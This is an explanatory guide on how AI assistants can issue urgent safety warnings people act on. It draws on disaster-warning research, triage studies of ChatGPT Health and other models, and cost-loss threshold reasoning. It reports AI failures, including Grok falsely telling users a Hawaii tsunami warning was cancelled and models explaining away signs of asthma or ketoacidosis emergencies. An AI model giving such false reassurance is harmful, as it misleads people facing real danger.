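# How an AI Should Issue Urgent Safety Warnings That People Will Act On

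## How people respond to a warning, and what changes when an AI gives it

An urgent warning is a message telling someone that serious harm may come within minutes, hours or a few days, and what to do about it. Governments, weather services and hospitals have issued these warnings for decades, by siren, broadcast, phone alert and bedside alarm. AI assistants now give them too, for example when a user asks about a symptom or an approaching storm, or mentions a danger while asking about something else.

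A man asks an AI assistant for help with a letter to his landlord. He writes that the boiler keeps going out and its flame has turned yellow. He wants the letter to be firm but polite, and asks for help with the tone because he has had a headache all day and has no patience left. Together, the headache and the boiler suggest carbon monoxide, a colourless, odourless gas that a faulty boiler can give off and that can kill people in their sleep. An assistant that notices this should leave the letter for later and tell him to get everyone outside and call for help. He may do it, or he may think the advice is excessive, open a window and go to bed.

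Few studies have measured what people do after an AI warns them of real danger. Most knowledge of the gap between a warning and a protective action (anything a person does to avoid the harm, such as leaving, sheltering or calling an ambulance) comes from research on hurricanes, floods, chemical accidents and phone alerts, so applying it to AI is an inference.

### The steps between a warning and an action

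Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and derived a sequence now called the Warning Response Model. The first step is hearing the warning. People can fail to hear a message that reaches them because they have stopped listening to that channel or hear only what they want to. The second step is understanding, which Mileti and Sorensen define as whatever sense a person makes of the message, right or wrong. A flood warning may lead one person to picture a wall of water and another to picture ankle-deep runoff. Some people take a 50% probability to mean that an event is certain, and others take it to mean that the event is unlikely.

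The person then decides whether to believe the warning and whether it applies to them, a step that Mileti and Sorensen call personalizing. After that they choose what to do and try to do it. They may not manage to do what they chose, as when a family decides to evacuate but can't find the pet. Throughout this process, people seek confirmation. They look for a second message, or call a relative to ask what the relative thinks and plans to do, and they go through the steps again with each new piece of information.

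The man with the boiler could fail to act on the warning at any stage. He might skim the reply for his letter and miss the warning. He might also believe the warning about carbon monoxide but still blame his own headache on a bad night.

Mileti and Sorensen allow for people who don't take every step in order, such as a teenager who evacuates for the chance to skip school and party with friends, or an older woman who goes because her daughter insists. They also concede that most of the studies behind the sequence relied on simple tests of correlation, so the sequence is safer to read as a description of what usually happens than as a tested account of causes.

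*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) starts earlier and breaks the decision into smaller steps. In this model, the process can begin with a warning, an environmental cue (a smell, a roar, a funnel cloud) or a social cue (neighbours packing the car). Once people have noticed and understood the cue or message, they form perceptions of the threat, of the protective actions open to them, and of "stakeholders", meaning the authorities, experts, media and others whose expertise, trustworthiness and responsibility they weigh. Then they work through a series of questions. The table roughly matches each question to the nearest step in the older sequence.

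| Question a person has to answer | Nearest step in the 1990 sequence | What the man with the boiler might think |
|---|---|---|
| "Is there a real threat that I need to pay attention to?" | Believing | It has been like this for weeks and nothing has happened. |
| "Do I need to take protective action?" | Personalizing | I slept badly, that's all. |
| "What can be done to achieve protection?" | Deciding | Would opening a window do? |
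| "What is the best method of protection?" | Deciding | Switch it off, or wake the children and stand in the rain? |
| "Does protective action need to be taken now?" | Deciding and responding | The engineer is coming on Thursday. |

People who can't answer a question about a warning with a clear yes or no look for more information until they can, then move on to the next question. A vague warning leaves them more questions to answer, and Lindell and Perry caution that people can keep searching until it is too late to act. Even people who have firmly decided to act may be unable to because they lack a car or a safe route, or because a family member is missing.

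The two models differ most in how they treat the action. In the 1990 sequence, nearly every step before the decision concerns the warning or the danger, and only one covers what to do. Lindell and Perry's model includes people's perceptions of whether the action works, what it costs, and how much time, effort and skill it takes. They report that perceptions other than risk sometimes matter more than the perception of risk. But their evidence is uneven. Cost and effort showed only small, non-significant correlations with whether people prepared for hazards such as earthquakes, perhaps because the preparations in those studies demanded little.

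The two models also differ on how people check a warning. Mileti and Sorensen describe a general desire for information that affects every stage, while Lindell and Perry tie the search to a particular unanswered question. Lindell and Perry's later model is more useful for an AI assistant, because the assistant can find out which question is holding someone up. The earlier model is still a useful list of the places where a warning can fail.

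Lindell and Perry also note that some toxic chemicals give no environmental cues. Carbon monoxide is one of them. The man can't smell the gas and sees no neighbours leaving. He has a failing boiler, a yellow flame and a headache, but he blames a neglectful landlord and a bad night, and he may not connect the three signs until the assistant does.

### Why people check first, and why they seldom panic

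Researchers use the term "milling" for the time people spend confirming and discussing a warning before they act on it. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), milling occurs whatever the hazard, the delivery technology or the source of the warning. The review predates today's chatbots, but people probably mill after a chatbot's warning too. They delay further by waiting until the family is together and by packing, filling the gas tank or securing the house.

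People mill even after an alert about a missile. In January 2018, a message to phones across Hawaii falsely warned of an incoming ballistic missile. *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) found that people who experienced the alert looked for more information and cues, and watched others do the same.

Milling, or seeking confirmation before acting, can make people more likely to take the recommended action if they succeed in confirming the warning, even though it delays them (Lindell and Perry). Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the hazard. People have time to make phone calls when a hurricane is two days away, but not when their house is filling with carbon monoxide. Better messages can shorten the delay. *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) found that people were less inclined to seek confirmation after longer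 mobile alerts than after shorter ones, though it measured intentions rather than behavior.

Kim, Martel and colleagues (2019), in *Wireless Emergency Alert messages*, studied behaviour by sending simulated phone alerts about an active shooter or an explosion on a college campus. Only about one in five recipients took immediate protective action. The team's account of its laboratory work, in the National Academies' *Summaries of Research Results from DHS-Supported Principal Investigators*, suggests what the others did. Students aged 18 to 26 received the alerts while instruments recorded their skin conductance, heart activity and blood pressure. The alerts aroused them physically, but most read only a few words before scanning their surroundings, many dismissed the alert or did not believe it, and many did nothing. Those in groups tended to discuss the alert with each other.

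A real alert would probably get more than one in five people to act, because a student wired to a machine, in a building where nobody else seems worried, has decent grounds for doubting that there is a gunman outside. Even so, the result is far from the reaction that officials tend to fear.

Officials have long feared that warnings will cause panic. Mileti and Sorensen recount that as Hurricane Carla approached in 1961, the state government decided against a general evacuation warning, partly because it expected panic, and left the decision to local governments. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the Japanese government delayed publishing forecasts of where the radiation would spread, on the grounds that they could cause panic. It apologised in May. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026)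 includes the Fukushima case in a review of 21 sources, 14 of which discuss how a belief in public panic affects responders' decisions. Thirteen of the 21 are conceptual papers, and only one directly tested whether people who hold such beliefs prefer different responses. The review establishes that accounts of disasters repeatedly describe this belief affecting decisions, but it doesn't show how often the belief causes a delay.

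Panic, in the sense of impulsive, selfish and uncoordinated behaviour, is rare in emergencies, according to detailed case studies and literature reviews cited in *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019). Survivors of fires, earthquakes and hurricanes commonly help one another. Observers often use the word "panic" afterwards for people who had good reason to run, given what they knew. The paper also reports that in some evacuations people acted individually and failed to coordinate, and that about 15% of people freeze in emergencies.

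We can be less certain that this applies to someone alone with a phone. Drury and colleagues explain much of the cooperation by a sense of shared identity among people facing the same danger, and the man with the boiler has no crowd around him. Nothing in their work suggests that being alone would make him more likely to panic. The campus study suggests he is more likely to do nothing, so a developer who has an assistant play down a danger to avoid alarming him would be guarding against the less common failure.

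### Three roles for an AI

An assistant may notice danger in a conversation, as with the boiler. It may relay or explain an official alert. It may also interrupt someone because of sensor data, such as when a watch registers a hard fall or a home system detects rising carbon monoxide. A single product can do all three, but the obstacles differ for each.

In conversation, hearing a warning is easy because the user is already reading. Believing and personalizing it are harder, since the user came for something else and no outside body has declared an emergency. When the warning comes from sensor data, it is often easier to believe because the system has a measurement, but harder to hear because the person may be asleep, driving or in another room.

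When an assistant relays an alert, an official body has already judged the danger, and the user is often milling, which means trying to find out whether the alert is serious. A wrong answer at that point can undo the warning. On July 29, 2025 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Pacific coast, and at 2.43pm local time the authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, wrote that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled it at 3.23pm and that "Hawaii is safe", according to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025). The warning stayed in force until after 10.30pm. Four minutes after making that claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way, so two people checking the same alert could have got opposite answers. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening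 emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, adds that AI-generated videos of giant waves were spreading at the same time, so people who turned to social media for confirmation also had to sort through fake footage.

### What an assistant can do that a siren cannot

A siren reaches everyone in earshot within seconds but conveys very little. Lindell and Perry observe that the fastest channels often carry the least information. An assistant can ask whether anyone else in the house feels ill, learn that two children are asleep upstairs, and adjust its advice. It can also answer the man if he asks whether opening a window is enough, and if he is still writing five minutes later, it can ask whether he has gone outside.

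The same ability helps with official alerts. Lindell and Perry complain that boil-water notices often don't say whether the advice applies to ice, brushing teeth, rinsing vegetables or washing dishes. No short alert could cover all of that, but an assistant can answer the question a particular household has, provided it has the current notice and answers correctly.

But the assistant usually can't see the scene. It knows about the yellow flame only because the man mentioned it. It also has no official authority, so it can't order an evacuation. According to Lindell and Perry, an extremely credible or powerful source may get people to leave at once without explaining why, but with any other source, each question the warning leaves open adds delay. How far people trust an assistant is a separate matter from its authority.

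Another weakness is that many assistants can only reply to messages. Once the man closes the app, the assistant may have no way to find out whether he left the house, and it can't warn a neighbour who never opened a conversation.

People normally confirm a warning with another source, through another channel, before acting on it, which is called milling. An assistant can answer "Are you sure?" with more detail, which may well help, but it can't be that second source. A man warned of a gas leak in his kitchen may need to hear it from the gas emergency line or his sister before he accepts it. The assistant does better to get him outside and have him call from there than to argue with him while he stays in the kitchen.

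### Hits, misses and false alarms

A hit is a warning about a real danger. A miss is a real danger that the AI did not warn about, or warned about too weakly. A false alarm is a warning of harm that does not come, like the Hawaii missile alert. The AI is also right when it stays quiet and there is no danger, though nobody notices.

A warning is a false alarm only if the danger wasn't there. The absence of harm doesn't make it one, because a good warning prevents the harm it describes. If the man leaves a house full of carbon monoxide and feels fine an hour later, the warning was still correct.

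News reports include possible examples of both hits and misses. TechRadar's *ChatGPT may have helped save a man having a stroke* describes a family who credit the chatbot with stopping them from letting the father sleep through a stroke. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) describes a man's allegation that the same chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. That miss would be worse than silence, which would not have weakened his own worry. These are only a family's account and an allegation in a lawsuit, and they don't show how often such things happen.

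Grok gave a false all-clear, but the tsunami passed without major damage. If the waves had been destructive, each person who stayed by the shore because of Grok's answer would have counted as a miss, even though the official warning had reached their phone.

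## Recognising an emergency in a conversation

An assistant can only warn about a danger it has noticed, and users often mention the telling detail for some other reason, as the man with the boiler did. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in medical triage, which means deciding how soon someone needs care and where they should get it. Under-triage is advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage is advising more. The studies below all concern illness, so applying their findings to a gas leak or a flood is an inference.

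### A test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the part of its chatbot meant for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two forms, one with only symptoms and history and one that added examination findings and test results. The team then varied the resulting 60 cases by the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance or transport, and whether the patient repeated someone's remark that the symptoms were nothing or were serious. This made 16 versions of each case, from which the team collected 960 responses.

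Each prompt asked for one of four levels of urgency. Three doctors had independently set the correct level using published guidelines. For half the vignettes they accepted only one level, and for the other half, the "edge cases", they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The main results come from the half with a single right answer.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
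| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% | 51.6% |

In the paper, the system correctly triaged 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies. It over-triaged the other 65% of non-urgent cases and under-triaged the other 52% of emergencies. The abstract puts the figures 35% and 48% right after the words "most dangerous failures", and some readers took them for error rates. For example, epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) describes the system as most error-prone in non-urgent cases (35%) and emergencies (48%).

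The over-triage was mild. ChatGPT Health told most of these patients to book an appointment, which was one level too high, and sent none to an emergency department. Some of the over-triage also looks like reasonable caution. ChatGPT Health told a young man with a three-day sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of 16 runs, mostly to rule out a strep infection, but never did so when the vignette included a negative strep test.

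The 52% figure represents 33 misses in 64 responses, all to only four vignettes about two patients. One patient was having an asthma attack and the other had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The team later tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 runs. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a much smaller comparison, also found that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both sent all five emergencies to hospital, including sepsis and an ectopic pregnancy. The British health service's online symptom checker referred one of them for a phone call with a nurse instead.

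Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the system recognises emergencies with a classic presentation and fails when the danger lies in how the illness is progressing. That may be right, but the conclusion is based on only two illnesses. A reviewer made this point in the paper's published *Peer Review File*, and added that the system's results look better when the textbook cases are included. Pooling the two sets gives 33 misses in 192 responses, about one in six.

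### Danger named and then explained away

The asthma patient was a 36-year-old man who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one version, his blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. Hard breathing should clear carbon dioxide, so a raised level during an asthma attack suggests that the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health described it as "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then reasoned that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that he could still speak in full sentences. In 13 of 16 runs, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers wrote that the model seemed to be waiting for the emergency "to become undeniable".

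The ketoacidosis results are odder than the headline suggests. From symptoms alone, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 runs. With laboratory results that confirmed the diagnosis, it under-triaged 5 of 16. One of those explanations noted that potassium and creatinine were "currently okay, which is reassuring". Those two readings were no reason to wait, because the others showed that the patient's blood was already turning acidic. (Four of the five misses came in versions with a Black patient. The study found no significant effect of race overall, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.)

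Reassuring but irrelevant details may also have affected whether ChatGPT showed its "Help is available" banner, which links to the US suicide and crisis line. In one vignette, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 runs when the vignette gave only his symptoms, and in none when it added normal blood test results, though a normal thyroid result is no evidence about the risk of suicide.

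The team then widened the test to seven patients with suicidal thoughts, each in two versions. The banner appeared for 4 of the 14 vignettes. It appeared for one of the six in which the patient had a method in mind, but in 23 of 32 runs for a patient who had none. The researchers call this pattern inverted relative to severity in the paper, but they told their reviewers that they found no systematic relationship with severity or with the presence of test results, so "inconsistent" is the safer word. The banner is separate from the reply, so a patient who didn't see it could still get advice. In the pills case, the reply advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

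### When somebody has said it is nothing

When a patient writes "My friend said it's nothing serious", the friend's opinion can shift the AI's advice towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the edge cases, the recommendation changed in 32 of 240 responses with a remark of this kind and in 8 of 240 without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), using a statistical model that allows for differences between vignettes. The raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

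According to the abstract, this happened when family or friends minimised symptoms, but the published numbers support a weaker claim. The remarks included false alarms as well as false reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. In the clear-cut cases, the remarks had no significant effect.

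A relative's opinion can therefore change the advice in a borderline case, but the study gives only slight evidence that it makes the advice less urgent. Borderline cases still matter because ChatGPT Health already tended to recommend waiting. When the doctors would have accepted either a visit within 48 hours or the emergency department, it chose the visit 73% of the time.

### How much of the failure came from the test

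OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of ChatGPT's performance in practice, because health conversations don't usually unfold as they did in the study. The prompt did require a single letter from A to D and rule out clarifying questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues answer that real users supply less information than a tidy vignette, so real performance is unlikely to be better.

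Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the original 60 vignettes, in one version each, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely. It fell back to 21% when they kept the rewritten message but asked for a one-letter answer.

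The free answers that counted as misses still told patients to act. For ketoacidosis without test results, the typical answer was to check glucose and ketones (the acids that build up in the blood) immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The scoring considered only the main recommendation, "get seen today", and marked it one level too low. A doctor on the team rated the two sampled answers of this kind as safe, and also disputed the original answer for the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, had written that no experienced clinician would delay such cases. Doctors evidently disagree about the patient who accounts for most of the misses.

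The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT misses emergencies. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues don't show that the models reliably catch them. They collected a fresh answer for each format, so they can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored, and they did not test ChatGPT Health itself. They also withdrew a claim in an earlier version of their paper that natural conversation "rescues" triage.

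In one of their smaller experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was given a similar asthma case and recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but in only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 25 to none, while two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats. Some of the contradictions between reasoning and recommendation in the Mount Sinai study may therefore come from making the model choose a category. A product that attaches an urgency label or colour to each reply could have the same problem.

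### Later models

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs or referrals in GPT-5.5 Instant's answers than in those from older models or other physicians. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, and independent tests of the same generation of models still find misses. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers questions about breathing problems. In its high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Each model gave only 50 such responses, so the 8% is four answers.

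*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a broader benchmark, tests whether a model gives the right advice at the right moment as the patient reveals more. It rebuilt 500 cases from real consultations and other medical sources and scored 11 models on a held-out portion. At each point, the correct response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a doctor, or recommend urgent care. Given only the patient's words, the models recommended urgent care in 73% of the cases that needed it. Adding a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised that to 76%. The most common remaining error was to recommend a doctor without conveying the urgency.

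The models did much worse when they should have asked a question first. Even with the instruction, they asked in only 33.5% of those cases, and mostly went straight to recommending a non-urgent appointment. Catching more emergencies often meant escalating more cases needlessly. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 10% of urgent cases, the lowest rate of the 11 models, but sent 17% of the other cases to urgent care. GPT-5.5 also helped to build the cases and classified all the replies. A length limit may have cut off some answers before they reached the advice.

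None of these tests covers the Health product, which OpenAI opened to adult users in the United States, including those on the free plan, on 23 July 2026. A lawsuit filed in a California court a day earlier sought to halt the product until independent auditors could verify that it was safe, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026). Better models have probably reduced the failures that the Mount Sinai team found in January, but measuring the improvement would require rerunning the test on the current product.

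### What is lost between the model and the person

All of these tests give the model a written case, whereas real users have to decide what to mention and then interpret the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the difference this makes with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in a scenario written by doctors, chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

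The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time when given the full scenario directly. For people using the same models, those rates were below 34.5% and 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group and named a relevant condition less often. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, far less often than when they worked alone, partly because users had left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never supplied more symptoms. Users also missed much of what the models told them. The models suggested an average of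 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users were scarcely better than chance at picking the correct ones.

The wording of the question mattered too. Some users asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards the harmless explanation they already had in mind. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

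The models date from 2024, and no participant was actually ill or frightened. Current models might do better with real users, though Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will carry over. Perfect communication would not have prevented every error either, since the models alone chose the wrong action in more than two cases out of five. But the study shows a weakness in the case for conditional advice. A doctor reading the conversation afterwards may be satisfied with "Go to hospital if your ketones are high", but this advice only protects a patient who reads that far, has a way to test, and comes back or acts on the result.

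### An order of work for the assistant

These findings suggest a procedure, though none of the studies tested it as a whole.

Before answering, the assistant should check everything the user has written for signs of danger, whatever they asked for. In two of the transcripts that Bean and colleagues read, the model focused on a single term ("Saudi Arabia" in one of them) that wasn't central to the case. The request for a firm but polite letter to a landlord could distract an assistant in the same way. The assistant should also combine details, like the yellow flame and the headache, even when they come in different messages.

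The assistant should then separate facts from reassurance. "It stopped when I ate something" is a fact and deserves some weight, whereas "My sister says it's just a bug" is an opinion from someone who may know less than the assistant does. The user's own explanation is also an opinion, so the assistant shouldn't assume that a bad night caused the man's headache. A normal test result is evidence only against dangers that the test could have detected.

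Whether the assistant should ask a question first depends on what the answer could change and what could happen during the wait. If every plausible answer leads to the same advice, the assistant should give the advice. For example, it should tell the man with the boiler to get everyone outside before it asks how old the boiler is. The answer matters more when someone says "I feel dizzy", because the cause could be a skipped meal or a stroke. Hua and colleagues say that the right reply is a question with brief safety precautions. When they sent that message to ChatGPT-5.5, it gave self-care advice, about a dozen signs that should prompt an emergency call, and some possible causes before it asked any questions. A better reply would have been one line telling the person to sit down, followed by a question about weakness on one side or trouble speaking.

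One or two questions are usually enough to recognise an emergency, if they separate the dangerous explanation from the harmless one. The assistant should also tell the user what to do if they can't answer, since many people won't write back. How likely the danger must be to justify a warning is a separate decision.

The last check is to compare the main recommendation with the most serious danger that the assistant's own reasoning treats as likely. If the assistant thinks early ketoacidosis is likely but recommends seeing a doctor tomorrow, either its reasoning or its recommendation is wrong. It should then raise the urgency or find a fact that rules the danger out. A lack of proof does not rule it out. The assistant also cannot rely on its own confidence to catch the error. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots made 23 under-triage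 errors in emergencies and rated their confidence as high in every one.

Some evidence suggests that instructions like these can help. In a preliminary trial, Fraile Navarro and colleagues told models to reason as a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how urgently someone must see the patient. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90% accuracy, the highest in their paper. The trial was a single run. Some models that reasoned at greater length did slightly worse because they escalated too often.

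### A possible case of diabetic ketoacidosis

Suppose a 23-year-old woman asks an assistant what she can eat to settle her stomach before a night shift. She says she feels sick and has been drinking water all day and running to the toilet. She has type 1 diabetes, so she wants something that won't upset her blood sugar. Her flatmate had a stomach bug last week and thinks the woman has caught it.

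The question is about food, but it mentions type 1 diabetes with nausea, great thirst and frequent urination. This is close to the Mount Sinai vignette, and ketoacidosis can become life-threatening within hours. She may well have caught the bug, as the flatmate thinks, but that doesn't lower the risk, because an infection can itself set off ketoacidosis.

The assistant should send her to emergency care without asking anything if she reports repeated vomiting, fast breathing or drowsiness. She has reported none of these, and a finger-prick test takes a minute or two, so a short delay is reasonable if she has the kit beside her. The assistant should leave the topic of food for later, tell her that this could be ketoacidosis, and ask her to check her glucose and ketones now. Because she may close the app before replying, the same message should tell her to go to the emergency department if her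 ketones are high or she can't test, and to go at once if she develops any of those more serious signs.

She writes back that her glucose is 320 milligrams per decilitre, the same as in the vignette, and that her ketones are high. She is keeping water down and would rather see how she feels after her shift. The assistant should recommend that she miss the shift and go to the emergency department now. Keeping water down helps against dehydration, but it doesn't remove the ketones or supply the insulin she lacks. An assistant could easily overlook this and reason that it looks early, that she can drink, and that a doctor's appointment tomorrow would do.

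## Deciding whether the risk is high enough to warn

Even in a house with a faulty boiler, a headache usually isn't caused by carbon monoxide. An assistant that warned of every possible danger would interrupt most conversations about health or home repairs, but one that waited for proof would often warn too late. It needs a warning threshold, the probability of harm above which it warns. Weather forecasters have worked on this problem since at least the 1920s, and their solution depends on both how likely the danger is and how bad it would be to warn needlessly or fail to warn.

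### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a protective action costs C and averts a loss of B if the danger is real. A person who acts pays C either way. A person who does nothing pays B if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, which averages pB when the probability of danger is p. Acting is the better choice when pB is greater than C, or:

p > C/B

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 at $10 an hour. A wolf that takes three sheep at $200 each costs them $600. C/B is 0.1, so the boy should have called them whenever he thought a wolf was more than 10% likely. The villagers in the story gave up after two or three false alarms, but they would have been no worse off for answering every call even if up to 90% had been false.

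Doctors use the same rule in another form. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the classic treatment threshold as harm/(harm + benefit), where harm is the cost of treating a healthy patient and benefit is the net gain from treating a sick one. If acting costs 1 and averts a loss of 100, the net benefit is 99 and the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, the same as C/B. The two forms are easy to confuse when someone states the costs as a ratio. If missing an emergency is five times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 1/(1 + 5), or one in six, not one in five.

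### What the warning itself costs

People may ignore a warning, so Roulston and Smith include a compliance rate, q, the chance that people will act on it. If q stays the same wherever the forecaster sets the threshold, the best threshold is still C/B, because in their model an ignored warning costs nothing.

Real warnings do cost something. They take up attention, and a needless one may use up some of the trust that the next one will need. Call this cost k. The person pays it whether or not they act, while the benefit arrives only if they do, so a warning is worth giving when:

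q(pB − C) > k, or p > (C + k/q)/B

For example, if C = 1, B = 100, k = 0.5 and q = 0.5, the threshold is 1% before counting the warning's own downside, k. Counting it adds k/q = 1 to C, which raises the threshold to 2%. If only one person in ten would comply (q = 0.1), k/q is 5 and the threshold rises to 6%.

The formula implies that an AI should warn less when people are less likely to listen, which may seem perverse. But a better message raises q, and anything that raises q lowers the threshold. Only people who act because of the warning should count toward q, so it is low for a woman who is already putting on her coat to go to hospital. The burden of the warning, k, is close to zero when a user has asked whether a symptom is serious, and much higher when a watch wakes someone at three in the morning.

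Roulston and Smith also consider what happens if people comply less as false alarms become more common. In their simplest version, the percentage of people who act on a warning equals the probability threshold for issuing it, so 30% of people act if the forecaster warns at 30%. If all forecast probabilities are equally common, the best threshold is about 58% when acting is only a very small burden. At the time, the UK Met Office used a 60% threshold for its early warnings of severe weather.

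An assistant's designers shouldn't borrow that figure. Roulston and Smith chose their relationship between false alarms and compliance for its simplicity and say that the real one is poorly understood, so it needs to be measured. They also tried a version of their model in which confident forecasts are rare, as they would be for emergencies in ordinary conversations. When people in that version are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts the average cost by less than 5%, because people act only on near-certain warnings, which seldom come.

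### Discrimination, thresholds and base rates

Signal detection theory distinguishes between discrimination, which is how well a detector tells danger from safety, and the threshold, which is where it draws the line between them. Suppose an assistant gives every conversation a danger score. Emergencies tend to score higher than harmless conversations, but the scores overlap. Lowering the threshold catches more emergencies but also flags more harmless conversations, and raising it does the reverse. Only better discrimination can reduce missed emergencies and false alarms at the same time. An assistant might improve its discrimination by using a better model or by asking a good question, such as whether the man's headache fades when he leaves the house.

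The rarity of emergencies matters just as much. Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 involves an emergency, and an assistant catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly flags 2% of other conversations. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 emergencies and wrongly flag 1,998 of the 99,900 other conversations. The positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are about real danger, would be 95 out of 2,093, or about 4.5%.

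The table shows how moving the threshold changes this detector's results, and what a better detector could do. The two rows with a moved threshold assume that the scores of emergencies and of harmless conversations follow bell curves of equal width.

| Per 100,000 conversations | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
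| Same detector, higher threshold | 87 | 13 | 500 | 15% |
| Same detector, lower threshold | 99 | 1 | 9,990 | 1% |
| Better detector | 95 | 5 | 500 | 16% |

A positive predictive value of 4.5% is low, but it is above the 2% threshold from the worked example, so these warnings do more good than harm on average. However, under the same bell-curve assumption, the least suspicious conversations that the original detector flags have only about a 0.2% chance of being emergencies. This is below the threshold, so the assistant should not issue warnings in those conversations. At that threshold, the higher setting in the table is better, even though it misses eight more emergencies.

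That conclusion depends heavily on B. If the loss is 10,000 times the cost of acting rather than 100 times, the lowest setting becomes the best of the three despite its 9,990 false alarms.

### Where current models draw the line

Developers often don't tell a model how to weigh a miss against a false alarm, so it ends up with a threshold that nobody chose. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, estimated these implicit thresholds using the Mount Sinai team's triage cases. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, asked separately for a recommendation, and worked out which relative weighting of misses and false alarms best explained the two sets of answers.

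ChatGPT Health missed about half of the clear emergencies and wrongly sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. On their default settings, the comparison models from other families caught 94% to 100% of the clear emergencies and had false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. Yet all the models ranked patients well. Given a random emergency and a random non-emergency, they would rate the first as more likely to be an emergency 95% to 99% of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as a needless referral, it sent roughly 50% more of the emergencies to hospital, with no increase in needless referrals.

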